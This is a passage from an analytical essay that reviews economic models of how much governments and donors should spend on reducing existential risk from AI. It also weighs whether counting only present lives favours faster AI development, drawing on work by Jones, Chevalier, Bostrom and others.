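Jones's January draft has the same results for the baseline, the two other dates and the future generation. A nearer danger raises the yearly share because people have less time to spread the cost and more years of life to lose. In the last row, Jones adds one later generation as large as today's population and counts each of its lives as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American. That triples the value at stake but does not triple the budget, because each further increase in spending is harder to bear and reduces the risk by less.

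The estimate rises from 1.8% in the rough calculation to 15.8% in the baseline mostly because the baseline assumes that spending is more effective. In the baseline, 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.275% of its size, 27 times the figure in the rough calculation. Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, compares the two calculations in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* and puts question marks next to the rough calculation's 0.01. Lashkari still praises Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data.

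### The simulations, and why a third call for nothing

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all of it, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When Jones raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

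The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers:

- the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline);
- the number of years of spending (10);
- what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6).

The product is 3, and the best budget falls to zero if the product is below 1. An initial risk of 0.1% would reduce the product to 0.3, as would a 1% risk if spending were only a tenth as effective. A best budget of zero therefore doesn't always mean that the risk is small, since in some runs the risk is close to 2% and spending hardly affects it.

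The averages depend on the ranges Jones chose. The main simulations cap the risk at 2%, although he cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. They also give almost no weight to risks as low as Yann LeCun's estimate, which is below 0.01%.

### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The baseline result fails the simple cost-benefit test Jones began with. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 at today's income. It would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million a life, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person.

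Jones seems to mix up units in the drafts. He counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but weighs the benefit against one year's cost. The mistake is easiest to see in the test for zero spending, which should not include the number of years. Without the 10, the baseline product is well below 1 and the best budget is zero.

A higher risk would offset this correction, so the whole argument doesn't fail. With a ten-year period, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP if the initial risk is 10% instead of 1%, and 8.3% if the risk is 5%. If Jones's other baseline assumptions hold, a country should start spending once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The simulation results change more. By a rough recalculation, the best budget would be zero in more than four-fifths of the main runs.

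With the correction, concern for future generations also matters more than Jones suggests. At a 1% risk, people who count only their own lives should spend nothing, while people who also count the one later generation Jones includes should spend about 2.7% of GDP.

The result for small budgets depends on an untested assumption about how much small amounts of spending would reduce risk. On Jones's baseline curve, $10 billion would lower a 1% risk by about 1 in 890,000. That would prevent about 380 expected American deaths, worth $3.8 billion, so the spending would break even if it were about 2.6 times as effective as he assumes. A small research field could plausibly be that effective, because its first few billion dollars can go to the most promising projects. If effectiveness were 0.01, as in the rough calculation, the corrected budget would be $1,000 a person over ten years, or about $34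 billion a year for the United States.

Jones's broad claim that countries should spend more is therefore easier to defend than his percentages. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at LeCun's low estimate of the risk.

### Chevalier's asteroid test

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's work, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger. But she doubts that the value of a statistical life or the response to Covid can show how much people are willing to pay to prevent extinction. So she looks instead at asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone and that governments already spend money on.

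Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid that might end civilisation at 1 in 700,000, and the chance of one that could destroy a city at 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the second figure and gets a total American risk of about 2.4 in a million a year. In 2022 NASA's DART mission deflected a harmless asteroid. Chevalier guesses that this and NASA's related work have halved the risk, at a cost of at most $3 billion. Over ten years, halving the risk prevents about 4,000 expected American deaths, at about $0.75 million each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life lost ten years from now.

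The implied value of $0.75 million is probably too low. Chevalier's calculation treats an asteroid that hits one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million. The government might also have been willing to pay more for safety than it did, just as someone who buys bread for £1 might have paid £3. Chevalier assumes that further spending would have worked equally well, in which case the government turned down more safety at the same price. She accepts that the implied value would be higher if further spending would have worked less well. However, she counts only American lives and only ten years of benefits, although she thinks the risk may have fallen permanently. Counting more lives or later years would lower the figure. Even after these adjustments, it is hard to believe that the United States spends what the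 VSL would justify.

Chevalier suggests two explanations. The first is that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths involved. Lashkari also questions whether the two are equally bad. But most people probably fear one disaster that kills many people more than the same number of separate deaths, so they would consider extinction worse than the sum.

Her evidence better fits her other explanation, that voters find small probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, while 60% gave it the highest priority. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of large near-Earth asteroids by 2020, but for years it provided little money for the search.

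The asteroid test therefore shows that governments don't follow Jones's standard, but it doesn't refute the standard. Chevalier herself says that his calculations may be right about what countries ought to spend. A critic could object that the VSL also comes from what people do, so it would be inconsistent to trust their choices about jobs and ignore their government's choices about asteroids. But a congressional budget is much weaker evidence of what citizens would pay, because workers who accept a risky job for more pay have some idea of the danger and bear it themselves. The test is still a good guide to what Congress will probably do, so an advocate who asks for 1% of GDP should expect to get far less.

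### Paying for other countries' safety

During the pandemic, people who stayed at home lowered their own risk more than anyone else's, and governments that bought vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. But research that prevents an AI from killing everyone protects every country, including those that paid nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride on the others' spending, even when all would gain by sharing the cost.

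Asteroid defence shows both the problem and a partial solution. Chevalier estimates that the EU spends about half as much per person on it as the United States, and that other countries spend hardly anything. But the European Space Agency launched the Hera mission to study the asteroid that DART hit, and American scientists are taking part.

AI could be a harder case, because a country that builds it faster can expect to get richer. Chevalier warns that if the United States restricted its own developers, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might take greater risks and offset some of the safety gained from the restrictions. This is a stronger objection to limiting AI development than to publishing research, which other countries can use without slowing down.

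Free-riding also affects how to read Jones's percentages. Chevalier takes them to mean that each government spends the same share of its own GDP. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it alone spent that share, total spending would be only about a quarter of what it would be if every government did.

### What hundreds of billions could buy

Jones does not say how to spend the money. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, suggests spending it on top computer scientists, a great deal of computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. Salaries would take only a small part of it. Paying 100,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $100 billion, less than a third of 1% of American GDP. Far fewer people than that now work on AI safety.

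Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety, describes its recent funding in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. $310 billion would pay for more than 1,900 grants of that size. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The funder says that its main constraint is staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A government that tried to spend 1% of GDP next year would probably waste much of it.

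Far more money could go to computing power. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI promised in 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, models a laboratory that divides its chips between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In one scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of AI services during an 18-month burst of progress, and the laboratory uses the chips for safety research, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, a reduction of more than two-fifths. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Both economists assumed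 how well safety work succeeds, and the difference between their results suggests that little is known about it.

The money could also pay for a delay in AI development. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate a safety budget from a decision to slow down. A delay might cost hundreds of billions of dollars in lost output that would not appear in any budget, much as the American response to Covid did. Jones wrote separately in 2024 about how much risk the benefits of AI would justify.

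Jones suggests raising the money through a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. The tax would make companies pay for some of the danger they create. In his interview with Gilson, he compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects the others to race whatever it does, so it races too, although all of them might prefer to slow down together. A tax on every company would raise money without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage, at least within one country.

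### What donors and governments spend in 2026

Spending on AI safety is growing fast from a very low base. DT Next cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. That estimate looks too low, since Coefficient Giving says it alone committed $168 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

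Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and their expected giving for the year. After Coefficient Giving, the largest are the OpenAI Foundation, at about $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, at about $200 million. The 13 figures add up to about $1.85 billion, but many are guesses, and the total counts some money twice because some funders give to one another.

Set beside American GDP of about $31 trillion, the sums look like this:

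| Yearly spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's AI programme | $1 billion | 0.003% |
| Expected giving by Manifund's 13 funders | $1.85 billion | 0.006% |
| Jones's rough formula, corrected | $34 billion | 0.1% |
| Jones's 1% | $310 billion | 1% |
| Jones's baseline | $4.9 trillion | 15.8% |

The donors' total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend. Public research grants are small by comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £1 million per project through *The Alignment Project*. Manifund puts the whole fund at just over £27 million, including support from companies and charities. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering university teams about $1.5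 million each for a year's work on making AI easier to understand and control. Even if companies and governments together spent ten times as much as the donors, the world's total would be about $20 billion, or less than 0.07% of American GDP.

Private donors alone now expect to spend nearly twice as much each year as Shulman and Thornley's AI programme would cost. The field is less neglected than when Shulman and Thornley wrote, so another $1 billion of public money would probably achieve less than it would have then. It could still be worth spending, especially on work that donors can't easily do, such as testing models that companies haven't released.

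## When counting only present lives favours faster AI

Leaving out future generations can change which policy looks best, as well as how much a government should pay for it. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and advanced AI might cure many of the diseases that would otherwise kill them. Counting only people alive today may therefore favour developing AI quickly, even at a real risk of extinction.

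### A gamble on a longer life

Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years without advanced AI. If developers build it, there is a chance x that it kills everyone at once. If it doesn't, better medicine gives her L more years instead of 40. Her life expectancy rises if

x < 1 − 40/L

If AI would add 20 years, so that L is 60, she gains on average if the risk is below 33%. If it would double her remaining years, the limit is 50%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses an L of 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The limit is then 97%.

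Few people would take such a bet, and Bostrom accepts that most would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The formula gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. If the woman faces a constant yearly risk of death and discounts future years at 3%, the 97% limit falls to 44%, and at 7% it falls to 26%. A high discount rate weakens the case for preventing distant disasters, but here it favours caution, because the danger is immediate and the extra centuries come later.

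The acceptable risk also depends on age. On this reasoning, an 80-year-old with nine years left who could gain another 20 should accept a risk of up to 69%, while a ten-year-old with 70 years left should accept no more than 22% for the same gain.

### How much risk Jones's planner accepts

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) asks when the benefits of AI would justify a risk of extinction. In the simpler of its two models, each year that society runs AI raises consumption by 10% but also carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society chooses when to switch it off. Jones's 2023 working paper, which sets out the calculations, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

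Running the AI for one more year therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and gains 10%, so society should start. As people get richer, an extra dollar does them less good and a year of life becomes worth more dollars. They should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

which here means when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility (μ). If μ is 1, people must become 55 times richer first. That takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. If μ is 2, they need to become only 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and brings a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year costs 12% and gains 10%, so they should never switch the AI on.

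The other model makes the danger a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10%, or makes consumption infinite at once, with and without halving the death rate:

| Curvature of utility (μ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
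|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When μ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because Americans are already fairly close to the ceiling on how good a year of life can be. The model sets no such ceiling on the value of living longer. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how likely a person is to be alive.

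A short calculation shows where the figures of 25% to 30% come from. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year. With a 1% death rate as well, a person's remaining life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Giving up 50 years for a chance at 67 is worthwhile if the chance of surviving is at least 75%, so a 25% risk is acceptable even if AI makes no one richer. In Growiec and Prettner's model, by contrast, AI raises consumption without lengthening lives, and the planner tolerates very little extinction risk when μ is above 1, however fast the economy grows.

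Jones's planner also counts people born later, but the formulas give the same percentages for a planner who counts only people alive today and discounts their future at 1% a year. The results therefore apply to the present-lives argument too.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Bostrom (2026) makes that the central question of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

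In his basic model, people have a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year until someone launches a superintelligence. A successful launch cuts this to 1 in 1,400, and a failed one kills everyone. Safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays that maximise life expectancy, including these:

| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
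|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety work is slow, and only a short wait is needed when it is fast. The longest delays in the table occur when the risk is high and progress on safety is slow or moderate.

A more detailed version separates the time it takes to build a superintelligence from any pause before releasing it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help them. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full release.

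The basic model exaggerates the harm from a short delay. Bostrom chose the 1-in-40 chance of dying each year because people have about 40 years left on average, but most of them will die towards the end of that time. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population, while the model assumes 2.5%. By a rough calculation, realistic death rates would turn the eight-month delay in the table into several years. There is still a case for haste, but it is much weaker than the table suggests.

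Bostrom doesn't treat his results as policy advice. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early to be useful, push AI development into less careful countries or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

### Objections to the gamble

In the comments on the online version, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said he was not claiming that only the interests of existing people matter. He sees his analysis as one part of a more complicated moral view.

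Another commenter pointed out that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have risked humanity's survival for a very small chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already take a narrower view than his, since they give little weight to foreigners or people not yet conceived. This fairly describes most cost-benefit analysis. But, as the commenter replied, caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy until the end.

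The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more worried about who decides, and argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. His answer to Kulveit is that an analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it. That is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but it wouldn't excuse a company that relied on such a paper to launch a dangerous system.

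Both models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk. One reason to treat the two differently, given by Growiec and Prettner (2025), is that people can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but this doesn't protect against extinction. Someone who cares about leaving descendants should therefore demand more than one year of extra life for each year put at risk.

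### What future generations lose from a delay

A planner who counts future generations may still accept a high risk of extinction to build AI. If the only choice is to build it now or never, choosing never would deny longer lives to later generations too. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born each year and AI would double how long they live. The population would eventually double too, so a planner who counted all these people equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

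Someone born in 2300 can have the same cures whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, but will never be born if AI kills everyone. Suppose a successful AI would end almost all ordinary deaths. About 620 million people, nearly 8% of those now alive, would die during a ten-year delay. If only present lives count, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If future lives count too, and humanity could otherwise last a billion years, ten years is only one part in 100 million of its future, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would be enough. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

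That comparison leaves out other dangers. Toby Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply about a 0.3% chance of existential catastrophe per decade. If a successful AI would have removed those risks, a ten-year delay has to reduce the danger from AI by at least 0.3 percentage points to benefit future generations. This is much more than one part in 100 million, but only about a twenty-fifth of the reduction people now alive should demand.

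Lower discount rates also tend to favour waiting. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. In one set of cases, a six-month pause cut the yearly risk from running AI from 1% to 0.95%. The pause raised welfare only when the discount rate was low and extra income lost its value slowly. Houlden also found that the acceptable risk falls if the economy can grow without AI, since society then gives up less by switching it off.

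### Whether to spend and whether to slow down

The two arguments mostly lead to the same conclusion about spending on safety, because research that makes AI less dangerous without delaying it benefits both people now alive and their descendants. People who accept a risk can still want to reduce it. Jones can therefore consistently find that people might accept a 25% risk for the sake of longer lives, and that spending at least 1% of GDP on reducing the risk could be justified without counting future generations.

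Counting only present lives can justify spending to reduce AI risk and still weigh against slowing AI down. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI programme would be worthwhile for Americans if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A one-year delay to an AI that would end ordinary deaths would have to cut the chance of extinction by almost 0.8 percentage points, or about 1 in 130, which is 500 times as much. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, the delay would have to cut the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point.

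Whether a delay could achieve that depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, a one-year delay would not be worth it for people now alive even if it removed the whole risk, assuming AI would otherwise end ordinary deaths. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, the delay would have to remove about a thirteenth of it to be worthwhile. If Paul Christiano is right that the risk of takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and most takeovers would be deadly, a delay that halved the danger would easily be justified. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rival countries. In its model, each country, acting selfishly, does best to pause once the risk of catastrophe passes a certain threshold.

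Many policies require spending and cause some delay. A compulsory test might hold back one company's model for three months, but medical research would continue with other models, so the test would probably delay cures by much less than that. A worldwide ban on training stronger systems would delay cures far more.

Advocates who count only present lives can therefore, without contradicting themselves, ask for research money, testing and, if the risk is high enough, a pause of months or a few years. They will find a ban of several decades much harder to defend, because many of the people it was meant to protect would die before it ended. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for speeding up AI mainly because of the benefits to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress. Advocates can't answer that argument by counting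 only present lives.

She could answer that the benefits are as speculative as the dangers. No agency has data showing that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, just as none has data on extinction. She could also argue that less powerful AI systems might provide many of the cures. Bostrom accepts that people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if effective anti-ageing treatments arrived without it. If those arguments fail, she needs a reason beyond present people's own survival, such as their concern for their descendants or their right to refuse the gamble. Shulman and Thornley's standard of candour would require her to give that reason openly, instead of counting only present lives when she asks for money and quietly dropping the calculation when she asks for a ban.
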